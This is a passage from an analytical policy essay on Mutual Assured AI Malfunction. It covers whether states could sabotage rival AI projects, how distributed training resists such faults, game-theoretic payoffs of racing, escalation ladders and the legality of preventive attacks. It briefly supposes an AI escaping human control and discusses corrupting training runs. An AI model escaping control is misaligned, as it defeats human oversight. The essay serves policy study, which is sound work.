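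A government that believed its survival was at stake could also raise several hundred billion dollars. Epoch AI found that US investment in AI datacenters, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of the country's economic output in early 2026, or more than $400 billion a year.

Time is the more serious obstacle. Companies now build the largest datacenters on empty land and start running them in under two years, so a bunker that took three to five times as long could take up to ten years. The record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months. Even if that growth slowed a lot, a bunker designed today might be too small to matter by the time it opened. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that hardening conflicts with racing, though a country with far more chips than its rivals could accept some delay.

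Few companies now build datacenters underground. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, calls bunkers an expensive, specialised niche, although the drone strikes on Amazon have renewed interest in them. A buried datacenter would be harder to destroy than an ordinary one, but not necessarily harder to find, because it would still need electricity from outside and somewhere to release its heat.

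### Delay or denial?

An AI project can continue after a datacenter it uses is damaged. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only slow a project down. Developers monitor a model closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from a saved copy.

Abecassis also doubts that an attack on the hardware could reach enough of it. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. A country has several types of AI chips, and different companies run them. Once operators noticed an attack, they could limit the damage with a step as simple as turning off the power.

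Abecassis's last piece of evidence comes from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which participants act out a race between governments. The United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is limited. An exercise's outcome also depends heavily on how much damage its organisers think an attack would do.

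The Stuxnet figure is an incomplete measure of the worm's effect because it counts the machines affected but not the time Iran lost working out what had gone wrong. An AI developer could also lose time to confusion. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use it for military work. Restarting from a saved copy helps only if the developer knows which copies are clean.

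Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, supports Abecassis's conclusion, arguing that the effects of cyberattacks last for days to weeks and that there are dozens of datacenter campuses. If each successful attack stopped a leading project for two weeks while its rival kept working, the rival would need 13 attacks to erase a six-month lead, and the defenders would learn something from each one.

The damage from physical destruction would last longer, but the speed of construction limits its effect too. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, an attack destroys 90 percent of it, and new chips keep arriving on schedule. After *t* years, the country would have 2<sup>*t*</sup> − 0.9 times its original stock instead of 2<sup>*t*</sup> times. It would regain its original stock in about 11 months and reach four times that stock only three and a half months late.

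This calculation assumes that the chip factories keep working and that someone is willing to replace the ruined datacenters. If the attacker also cut off the supply of chips, the delay could be much longer, so the fragile supply chain matters to the authors' case. But their wider plan includes making more AI chips outside Taiwan, which would gradually make the supply chain less fragile.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute the points about saved work, Stuxnet or the exercises, and do not estimate how long any form of sabotage would hold a project back. They argue instead that a state expecting sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked it, leaving less for research. If the state continued anyway, its rivals could move on to more severe measures. They say MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, because it "slows bids for dominance".

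This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it sets a lower standard than the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction implies. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects "for some years" until states can verify each other's conduct. But if each attack delays a project by only weeks or months, sabotage would have to continue to gain those years, like the "ongoing" American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme to which they compare it. A government that expected only a delay might also race anyway.

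### Training across several sites

Wildeford and Delaney warned that AI would become harder to disrupt as developers relied less on particular facilities. By 2026 this had begun to happen, mainly because single sites could not supply enough electricity. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. Meta wants to support models that need millions of chips, and is planning for data-centre regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart.

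Other companies also combine multiple clusters or datacenters. Lockwood notes in *Multicluster training* that OpenAI confirmed using more than one cluster of chips to train GPT-4.5. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that joins its Fairwater datacenters into a larger system. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run, about eight times the power of today's largest site, would be technically feasible across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometre fibre network.

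Spreading a training run across several sites does not automatically protect it. In the usual method, all the chips work in step and wait for one another, so a fault in one place can hold up the rest, and each added site is another place where a fault can occur.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by the Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a way around this. The method divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on different data and regularly sends its changes to a central program. Once enough learners have reported, the program combines the changes it has received and sends back the result. If one learner fails, the others continue, and it catches up later.

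The team tested the method by simulating faults in very large systems. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system with 2.4 million chips would have a failure about every 13 seconds. The table gives the share of time the system spent on useful work.

| How the chips are organised | 150,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One group that stops for every fault | 72% | 18% |
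| One group that can continue without the faulty chips | 88% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 86% |

These results concern accidental chip failures, which happen at random and a few at a time, whereas a saboteur would try to cause many at once. The learners also depend on shared software, which an intruder might corrupt. But having separate learners would still help after an attack on a building. A project with eight equal learners at eight sites could lose one site and keep about seven-eighths of its computing power, while a project that trains synchronously might stop until its engineers had reorganised it.

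An intelligence recursion might be even easier to spread across datacenters than a training run. Thousands of AI agents would do much of the work by reasoning and running experiments, and they would not all need to exchange data constantly. Destroying one datacenter would then stop some of the agents while the others kept working.

### A default that needs upkeep

In April 2025, the unnamed defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article thought that doubts about whether sabotage would work were not yet a problem, given "terrible security and few frontier datacenters". The defender expected that states would eventually have to deal with those doubts. Since then, the number of large datacenters has grown, and developers are learning to train models across them.

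The forecast that states can cripple each other's AI projects therefore increasingly depends on the recommendation that they keep those projects vulnerable. The defender suggests that states might keep their chips in a few places even when they no longer need to, disclose where the chips are and how they are used, and forgo certain protections.

AI projects could fairly be called vulnerable to sabotage by default in 2025, since nobody had set out to make them so. Hendrycks and Khoja are careful to write that AI development is "currently vulnerable". That vulnerability is weakening because engineers are solving ordinary problems with electricity and broken chips. Since people usually expect a default to last if nobody does anything, "MAIM is the default" is a poor forecast unless states take the measures the defender recommends, though it may have been a good description when the paper came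 out.

Delaney's own forecast also falls well short of a default. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is roughly 25 percent. These numbers are one analyst's guesses, but he is fairly sympathetic to the theory.

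States could preserve some of the vulnerability without an agreement. The defender suggests threatening to sabotage any project that tries to build a large underground datacenter. This threat is practical because such a datacenter would take years to build and rivals could probably see the work. It would be much harder to forbid a company from repairing its software or making its training tolerate faults, because those changes are difficult to see from outside and companies have good commercial reasons to make them.

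#### The 1972 treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues have a precedent for rivals agreeing to remain vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles to two sites each, and later to one. Each feared that a working defence would tempt the side that had it to strike first, or force the other side to build more missiles to overcome it.

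The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that rivals can see an advantage in leaving themselves exposed. But neither country knew how to build a defense that could stop a large missile attack, so both would have stayed vulnerable for years without the treaty. They remained vulnerable after the United States withdrew in 2002. An agreement to keep AI projects vulnerable would be harder, because it would have to hold back improvements that companies already know how to make.

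The ABM Treaty also restricted specialised military equipment that was hard to hide. American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. Inspectors might find an underground datacenter by satellite too, but satellite images wouldn't show that a computer network had been made more secure.

MAIM also differs from the ABM Treaty in what it would leave exposed. Under the treaty, cities stayed open to attack, while both countries protected their missiles in concrete silos and submarines so that neither could disarm the other by striking first. Under MAIM, states would leave the AI projects themselves open to sabotage.

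## Can the threat of sabotage deter a state that would lose its project either way?

Even if states can wreck each other's AI projects, threatening to do so may not deter anyone. In a passage from their RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state that gives in to the threat has to halt its AI development, so its loss is "essentially the same" as if it had suffered a maiming attack. A state that ignores the threat might also lose its programme, but it might win the race.

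Abecassis makes a similar objection in the essay for MIRI. He expects that sabotage would only delay a project, and he doubts that a delay would deter a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that a rival will.

### When racing pays

A made-up example shows how much these objections matter. Suppose that building a superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and that the state gets 0 if it stops or if rivals sabotage the project. Let *p* be the probability that rivals attempt sabotage and succeed. The expected value of racing is 100(1 − *p*), which is above zero whenever *p* is below 1. Even if *p* is 95 percent, the state can expect 5 from racing and 0 from stopping.

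If sabotage also does 40 units of harm beyond the loss of the project, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 100 − 140*p*, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 71 percent. If both sides also gain 20 from mutual restraint, racing has to be worth more than 20, which requires *p* to be below about 57 percent.

Let *G* be how much better success is than stopping, and *L* how much worse a failed attempt is than stopping. Racing has a higher expected value than stopping when the probability of failure, *p*, is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). The RAND objection is that *L* is close to zero.

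| What the state faces | *G* | *L* | Racing pays when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs it only the project | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| The attempt costs 10, whether or not it succeeds | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Restraint is worth 20, and a failed attempt forfeits this | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Sabotage does 40 of further harm | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Sabotage does 40 of further harm, and restraint is worth 20 | 80 | 60 | 57% |

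The second row matters because deterrence by denial works badly when a state loses little by trying and failing. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Mueller discusses how to deter attacks on AI projects and notes that an attacker who risks very little has little reason to hold back, however poor the odds. The same is true of a state deciding whether to race. Building a superintelligence would be very expensive, but companies already buy most of the necessary chips and datacenters to sell AI services, so the additional cost of racing might be small.

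The benefits of restraint deter a state only if it would lose them by trying and failing. If both sides went back to their old bargain after a failed attempt, the state would still have its 20, and *L* would be zero again. Mueller therefore advises making rewards ongoing and dependent on good behaviour.

Fear of an accident could also make restraint more attractive. Root (2026) models the race using game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose a state that completes its superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of losing control of it, and that losing control would do it 100 of harm. Completing the project is then worth 60 on average, and if sabotage would do 40 of further harm, racing is worthwhile only when *p* is below 60 percent.

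Abecassis also notes in MAIM's favour that leaders are often averse to risk, so they might refuse a gamble even when they would gain from it on average, especially if they would probably lose a huge investment or start a conflict. This is plausible, but it also depends on failure leaving the state worse off than stopping would. Otherwise, even a very cautious leader has nothing to lose by trying.

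### Where the extra cost comes from

The lower steps of the escalation ladder, such as covert interference with a training run, mainly damage the project itself. Most of the further harm in the example would have to come from attacks on other targets or the risk of a wider war. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably need "broader punishment" of this kind to outweigh the prize, which would make it much more dangerous than denial alone.

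*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats the danger of military escalation as part of what makes sabotage a deterrent. It warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic attacks, which would be "a dangerously unstable situation".

If sabotage only delays a project, the punishment has to be larger. Suppose a delayed project is still worth 60. Even if sabotage were certain to work, rivals would have to threaten more than 60 of further harm to make stopping the better choice. If it had an 80 percent chance of working, they would have to threaten more than 85.

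Another difficulty is that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could, as Mazarr points out, prevent them from striking at all. The punishment would then fall only on states whose projects fail, as in the example. If rivals imposed the 40 of harm while the project was still under way, whether or not it later succeeded, racing would be worthwhile only when *p* was below 60 percent instead of 71 percent. But rivals would have to act earlier, when they had less evidence that the project was dangerous.

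#### How much is the prize worth?

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligence as an enormous prize to explain why rivals would risk a confrontation to stop a project to build it. But a larger prize also makes racing more attractive. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the prize is much smaller. He thinks even a state with a large AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power, which could respond to serious threats with nuclear weapons.

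If Fearon is right and the prize is worth only 30, then with 40 of further harm, racing is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 43 percent. But rivals who agreed with him would also have less reason to risk a war over another state's AI project, so *p* would probably be lower too. It is therefore unclear whether a smaller prize would make deterrence work better. Leaders' beliefs are what matter here, and Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AI could do for its military.

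Stopping can also be worse than in the example. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. If a state expects its rival to continue after it stops, stopping might be worth −50 and suffering sabotage −90. The state would then do better by racing whenever *p* is below 79 percent, up from 71 percent.

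This gives a state that threatens sabotage a reason to limit its own AI development too. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

### Is MAIM useful if it cannot prevent superintelligence?

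Hendrycks and Khoja respond to both objections by arguing that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Rivals could make a determined state spend heavily on protection, steer it away from the most dangerous methods, and learn about its intentions from how it responds to pressure.

#### Steering a rival towards safer methods

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend tying the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage could then continue its AI research using other methods.

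This is a good answer to the RAND objection, because a state that obeys no longer loses its whole programme. Suppose slower research with people in charge is worth 50 to the state, while a recursion is worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if rivals sabotage it. The state then does better by starting a recursion only if *p*, the chance of sabotage, is below 50 percent, even if rivals threaten no harm beyond the loss of the project. Denial alone could therefore deter a state from a particular method, though Hendrycks and Khoja don't set out the argument in these terms.

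The original proposal also allows this interpretation. Wildeford and Delaney took its intended outcome to be "peace through constrained AI development", probably with both countries agreeing to go more slowly. Rehman and colleagues' comparison between halting and suffering an attack is weaker if a state has to give up only its most dangerous work.

However, the state must believe that its rivals will leave its slower research alone. If they might attack that too, it gains less by obeying. The rivals must also be able to tell the permitted research from a recursion, which may be difficult. The reply also does not overcome Abecassis's objection about delay. If a recursion delayed by sabotage were still worth 60, the state would do better to start one than to accept slower research worth 50, even if it knew sabotage was coming.

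#### Making a rival spend more

Having to protect its project would slow a determined state down, but the protection could also make the state harder to deter. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the state, that sabotage has a 70 percent chance of working, and that the state would lose only its project if it did. Racing is then worth 30. If the state spends 20 on protection and lowers the chance of successful sabotage to 40 percent, racing is worth 60 − 20, or 40, so the state has more reason to race than before.

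#### Learning what a rival intends

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its project and refuses demands for transparency despite growing pressure, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could then justifiably consider "sober next steps".

A state might harden its project for other reasons, such as worry about thieves or about an attack by someone who has misjudged its research. To help keep the peace, Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, along with formal promises not to attack a rival's AI. Mueller also advises states to reduce weaknesses that might invite an attack, and notes that most protective measures add little to a state's ability to attack others. A US government that followed this advice might look belligerent by Hendrycks and Khoja's standard.

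Refusing every offer of inspection would be better evidence of bad intentions than hardening alone, and Hendrycks and Khoja have the two together in mind. But this evidence does not deter anyone by itself. It helps other states decide whether to escalate, so deterrence again depends on the threat of punishment.

#### Has the aim changed?

Hendrycks and Khoja still conclude that MAIM "deters destabilizing ASI projects". They consider a state that would race at any cost, but they do not expect a real state to do so if it anticipates a "robust response".

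Hendrycks and Khoja therefore defend deterrence and also make a weaker claim about what MAIM could achieve if deterrence failed. Steering a state away from a recursion is still deterrence, though of a narrower activity than building a superintelligence. Slowing a state down and learning its intentions can be valuable, but a state that carries on regardless has not been deterred. The "robust response" includes increasingly severe sabotage and possibly something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja never say how much of the deterrent effect comes from the loss of the project and how much from fear of what might follow. Abecassis thinks it would have to come mostly from that fear, and they give no reason to think he is wrong.

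### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features of mutual assured destruction. They think MAIM lacks four of them and are uncertain whether it has the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliatory deterrence, whereas MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" or on knowing who carried out an attack. The table shows how far that reply answers each point.

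| Feature of MAD | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Does the reply answer this? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear redline | AI progress has no equivalent of a nuclear launch | No, rivals must still decide when to act |
| Visible attack | States might hide projects or misjudge how dangerous they are | No, rivals must see a project in time to stop it |
| Known attacker | AI attacks could be hard to trace | Yes, if the aim is only to disable a project |
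| Forces that survive a first strike | Future AI attacks might prevent retaliation | Largely, because sabotage comes first |
| Reliable counterattack | Sabotage might fail, and developers could rebuild or move | No, sabotage must still work |
| Weapons that stay under control | An AI could escape human control | No, though this is also a reason to stop the project |
| Mutual understanding | Few officials yet think in these terms | No, a threat deters only those who know of it |

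The reply is most convincing about attribution and a sabotaged state's ability to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state should punish after an attack by a swarm of AIs with no clear operator. The unnamed defender commenting under their article was puzzled by this, because MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AIs. The defender added that missile strikes are easy to attribute, and that a state whose project has been sabotaged can usually still sabotage its rival's.

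But most of the other features matter for any kind of deterrence. Abecassis drew his own conditions from general research on deterrence, including earlier work by Mazarr, and they overlap with these features. So Hendrycks and Khoja can reject the comparison with nuclear weapons and still face much the same objections. Another critic, Arnold, had already distinguished MAIM from MAD a month before their reply, writing in AI Frontiers that retaliatory strikes were not MAIM's core mechanism.

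#### MAD can tolerate more doubt

Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that MAD has succeeded even though its assumptions have not always held up in practice. They infer that critics should not hold MAIM to a perfect standard either.

This argument is weak because nuclear retaliation is so destructive that it can deter without being certain. Mueller notes that leaders are likely to take even a small chance of catastrophic loss seriously. If a successful nuclear attack were worth 100 and retaliation would leave the attacker with a loss of 9,900, attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation were below 1 percent. If an AI project were also worth 100, and sabotage would destroy it and impose a further loss of 40, racing would be worthwhile unless sabotage had at least a 71 percent chance of working. Doubts about whether the threat would succeed could therefore undermine MAIM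 even if similar doubts would hardly weaken MAD.

#### Can an anonymous threat deter?

A threat can influence a state that does not know who is behind it. A government that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason not to start, whether the saboteur is Chinese or Russian. Anonymity could even make the threat more believable because, as Mueller observes, an attacker who expects to stay hidden is very difficult to deter with threats of retaliation. Delaney suggests that China could secretly hire American criminals to cut a datacenter's fibre-optic cables or damage its connection to the power grid. Chinese leaders might be willing to do this but not to fire a missile.

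Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that denial does not require attribution. But they also want sabotage to "communicate rising discomfort" and a willingness to go further, and a government cannot understand that message if it thinks the cables broke by accident. If it suspects sabotage but does not know who is responsible, it cannot ask what would make the attacks stop, and it might blame the wrong country.

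A state could partly avoid this problem by announcing which projects it would not tolerate and then denying responsibility for particular attacks. The victim would probably know what had provoked the sabotage but might lack the proof to justify retaliation. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to conceal may also have smaller effects. To do serious damage or send a clear warning, a state would probably have to reveal itself and accept the risk of retaliation.

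#### Can the authors keep the comparison?

Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that the case for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. This is harder to accept because the original paper used the parallel as more than a teaching aid. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, the paper predicts "a dynamic similar to nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction", which suggests that sabotage could produce similar restraint.

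MAIM's defenders can fairly say that it works differently from MAD, and Wildeford and Delaney did test it against some conditions it does not need. But if the two work differently, MAD's success is only weak evidence that MAIM would succeed. MAD shows that rivals can live with mutual vulnerability when the alternative is the destruction of both. It gives little evidence about whether they would give up an AI project because someone might sabotage it.

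### Delaney's estimates

In December 2025, Delaney published three probabilities, of 70, 60 and 60 percent, which multiply to about 25 percent. He describes this as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by six months or more.

That description doesn't quite fit Delaney's own definitions. His second premise, that a fearful China will sabotage American AI, already includes the six-month delay, so the chance of the delay is 70 percent of 60 percent, or 42 percent. The 25 percent figure is the chance that the United States suffers the delay and then backs down. That figure also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where Washington takes the threat seriously and never races, so China has no need to attack. Delaney recognises this possibility elsewhere in the essay. He says there that if American leaders expected China to attack and expected to back down themselves,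 their best strategy might be not to race, or at least not visibly.

The premises also affect each other. Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. An American promise of severe retaliation could therefore lower the second probability as well as the third.

His figures can be combined with the payoff example by counting a six-month delay as successful sabotage, an assumption that favors MAIM. With a 42 percent chance of sabotage, racing is still the better choice when sabotage causes further harm of 40 and restraint is worth 20. If restraint is worth nothing, the further harm would have to exceed about 138 to deter the state, more than the value of success.

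Delaney's reasons for expecting the United States to back down are consistent with this. In his account, it gives way mainly because it fears a third world war, and much less because it fears losing an AI project. He argues that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and that a settlement in which both countries survive would satisfy most American aims. He also warns that hawks might reject a settlement as weakness, or that Washington might think China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" came to nothing.

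## Would sabotage and threats of sabotage stay limited?

Delaney expects the United States to give way to sabotage mainly because it fears a third world war. A threat that relies on this fear is useful only if nobody has to carry it very far. MAIM's supporters therefore need a reason to think that states could sabotage each other's AI projects, repeatedly if necessary, without starting that war.

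### The escalation ladder

Their main reason is that a state would climb the escalation ladder one step at a time, and only if the rival carried on.

| Step | Example | What could make the conflict spread |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Stealing research or model weights | Very little, since rivals already spy on each other |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run | The victim blames the wrong state |
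| Open cyberattack | Disabling a datacenter or its power plant | Homes and hospitals lose power too |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at datacenters | People die on the victim's own territory |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening assets unrelated to AI | The dispute is no longer only about the project |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that if one happened, having datacenters in remote places would limit the deaths. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that when talks have failed to show a rival what a state will not accept, "early escalations themselves act as a message".

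Delaney finds the point about warnings persuasive. He expects China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate and show Washington that Beijing was not bluffing.

But his own list of what China might do extends to nuclear attacks. Above covert sabotage he puts frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, followed by conventional missile strikes and then tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. At the top are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the United States and, he estimates, set AI development back by years. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

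The forms of sabotage most likely to stay limited also do the least damage to a project. If a cyberattack delays the developer by only a week or two, a rival determined to stop the project will soon have to consider a more destructive attack. Physical attacks are unnecessary only as long as cyberattacks work, and cyberattacks may become less effective as developers learn to keep training when part of their system fails.

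Mazarr thinks the upper steps are not credible either, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds, since a few very large sites hold much of the computing power. But to reach a datacenter in Texas, China would probably have to use intercontinental missiles, which it built to carry nuclear warheads. American officers could not be sure whether an approaching missile carried one.

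The top step of Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder includes threats to assets beyond the AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja are vaguer about how far a state should go. They would allow "sober next steps" against a defiant rival, presumably harsher than what it has already endured, but they do not say whether these steps stop at bombing a datacenter or include war.

They may have left this open on purpose, because they regard ambiguity as useful in deterrence. But the ambiguity makes their case for restraint hard to assess, since the harshest steps on the escalation ladder have to be frightening enough to stop a defiant rival.

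### A change of wording

Hendrycks and colleagues softened their description of the threat within weeks of publishing the paper. They wrote in the summary of 5 March 2025 that states "may preventively sabotage" competing AI projects, but in the version of 14 April that they "may threaten to sabotage" destabilizing ones.

The new wording describes deterrence, whereas the old wording described what happens after deterrence fails. The new wording also covers fewer projects, because any rival's project competes with a state's own but only some endanger the balance of power.

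There is no good evidence that this change was a concession to critics. The April version came a month after Rehman and colleagues published their critique at RAND on 13 March, but the timing does not show that the critique caused the change. Hendrycks and colleagues also did not make the change throughout, since rivals in the April abstract still meet a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage".

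A state cannot threaten sabotage convincingly unless it is prepared to carry it out, so the difference between threatening sabotage and committing it matters less than it might seem. If the rival ignores the threat, the state has to attack or reveal that it was bluffing.

### Sabotage can be deterred too

Rehman and colleagues worry that states would attack because of bad intelligence, and Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that even with perfect intelligence, rivals may decide that sabotage is not worth the risk, because the targeted state can threaten to retaliate.

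Wildeford and Delaney give the example of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration set out when the United States might use nuclear weapons. They take it to mean that Washington might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The review's phrase is "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a category that includes attacks on civilian infrastructure. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could therefore carry some risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike would carry more. China's leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

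The unnamed defender who commented under their article largely accepts this. The commenter calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. This is an important concession. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI projects to stay vulnerable partly because protecting them would take so much time and effort, but a government can threaten retaliation quickly, and the threat requires little unless somebody tests it.

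#### The same threat as evidence for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American nuclear threat themselves, but to show that a deterrent can work without a precise redline. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

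The example supports their point about vague threats only if fear of nuclear retaliation is what keeps rivals from attacking American power plants. In that case it also counts against MAIM, because the same fear would discourage rivals from disabling the plant that serves a datacenter, the maiming attack that Hendrycks thinks would make missiles unnecessary.

Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that the United States would not start a nuclear war over one power plant, so rivals could carry out smaller attacks without provoking one. That is probably true, but a saboteur would have to guess which attacks were small enough, and this would push a cautious government towards attacks that barely delay the project.

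The grid's record is also weak evidence about a race to superintelligence. Russia and China may never have had a strong enough reason to black out American cities in peacetime. A government that expected to lose its independence within a year would have a much stronger reason to test how much sabotage its rival would tolerate before retaliating.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that China's leaders rate the harm from American domination at 100 and the harm from a nuclear war at 200. A small cyberattack that lowers the chance of domination by 10 percentage points is worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. An attack that lowers the chance of domination by 60 points could justify up to 30 points of added risk. If retaliation is a serious possibility even after a small attack, a frightened government might do better to skip the warnings and begin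 with the more effective attack.

### Would belief in superintelligence lead to war?

The most systematic study of this danger is more reassuring. In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI. They consider three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms.

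If governments seldom start preventive wars, a threat to escalate to the top of the ladder is less believable, so this finding helps MAIM's supporters less than it first appears to. It still leaves room for covert sabotage, which a state can carry out without starting a war.

Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Most discussion of MAIM assumes the opposite, with China attacking an American project that is about to leave it behind.

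Some American analysts are already considering how their country might act against China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. These planning recommendations do not show that Washington intends to attack.

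RAND later published the research under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concluded from it that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Policy experts then have to choose between telling leaders how much AI could change the world and saying little in the hope that things stay calm.

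*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same trade-off. States have started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Their complacency could make them underestimate the danger of an AI escaping control and also make them less likely to attack. The paper adds that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible.

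MAIM cannot work on leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction. Hendrycks and Khoja expect officials to take it more seriously, and Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race to raise China's awareness of the risks. If leaders do take superintelligence more seriously, the threat of sabotage will become more credible, but so will the case for a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja blame that danger on the race, not on MAIM.

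### Is sabotage self-defence?

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive one, and its rivals are only trying to preserve some balance of power. They call the threat of sabotage a "proportionate and justifiable response" to a state seeking complete power, which might free that state from the fear of nuclear retaliation.

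This has some force as a moral argument, since other countries do not have to wait while a rival builds the means to subdue them. But it works only if everyone agrees on who is seeking dominance. In a close race, each government will probably say that it is racing only because the other one is. China could then sabotage an American project in self-defence, the United States could do the same to a Chinese project, and each would regard the other's attack as unprovoked.

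#### Imminence

International law is less favourable to Hendrycks and Khoja. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. A state may use force with the other state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

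Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. But they are discussing AI research in general, and a recursion that might soon produce a superintelligence would be more alarming.

Some lawyers also interpret imminence more broadly, asking whether a state has reached its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack itself is some way off. A state facing a rival's recursion could argue that it would be helpless once the recursion had finished. But it would still need evidence that the rival meant to attack, not just that it was building something that could be used in an attack.

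Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is a discouraging precedent. Israel argued that it had to act before Iraq could build nuclear weapons, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. It did so even though a reactor is more obviously connected to a weapon than a datacenter is.

#### Proportionality and coercion

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, which roughly means a state may use only the force it needs to stop the attack. Corrupting a dangerous training run might meet this standard. Disabling a power plant that also supplies a city would be harder to justify. Attacking assets unrelated to AI would be harder still, because it punishes the rival without directly stopping its project. Hendrycks and Khoja's term "proportionate" therefore describes the lower part of the ladder much better than the top.

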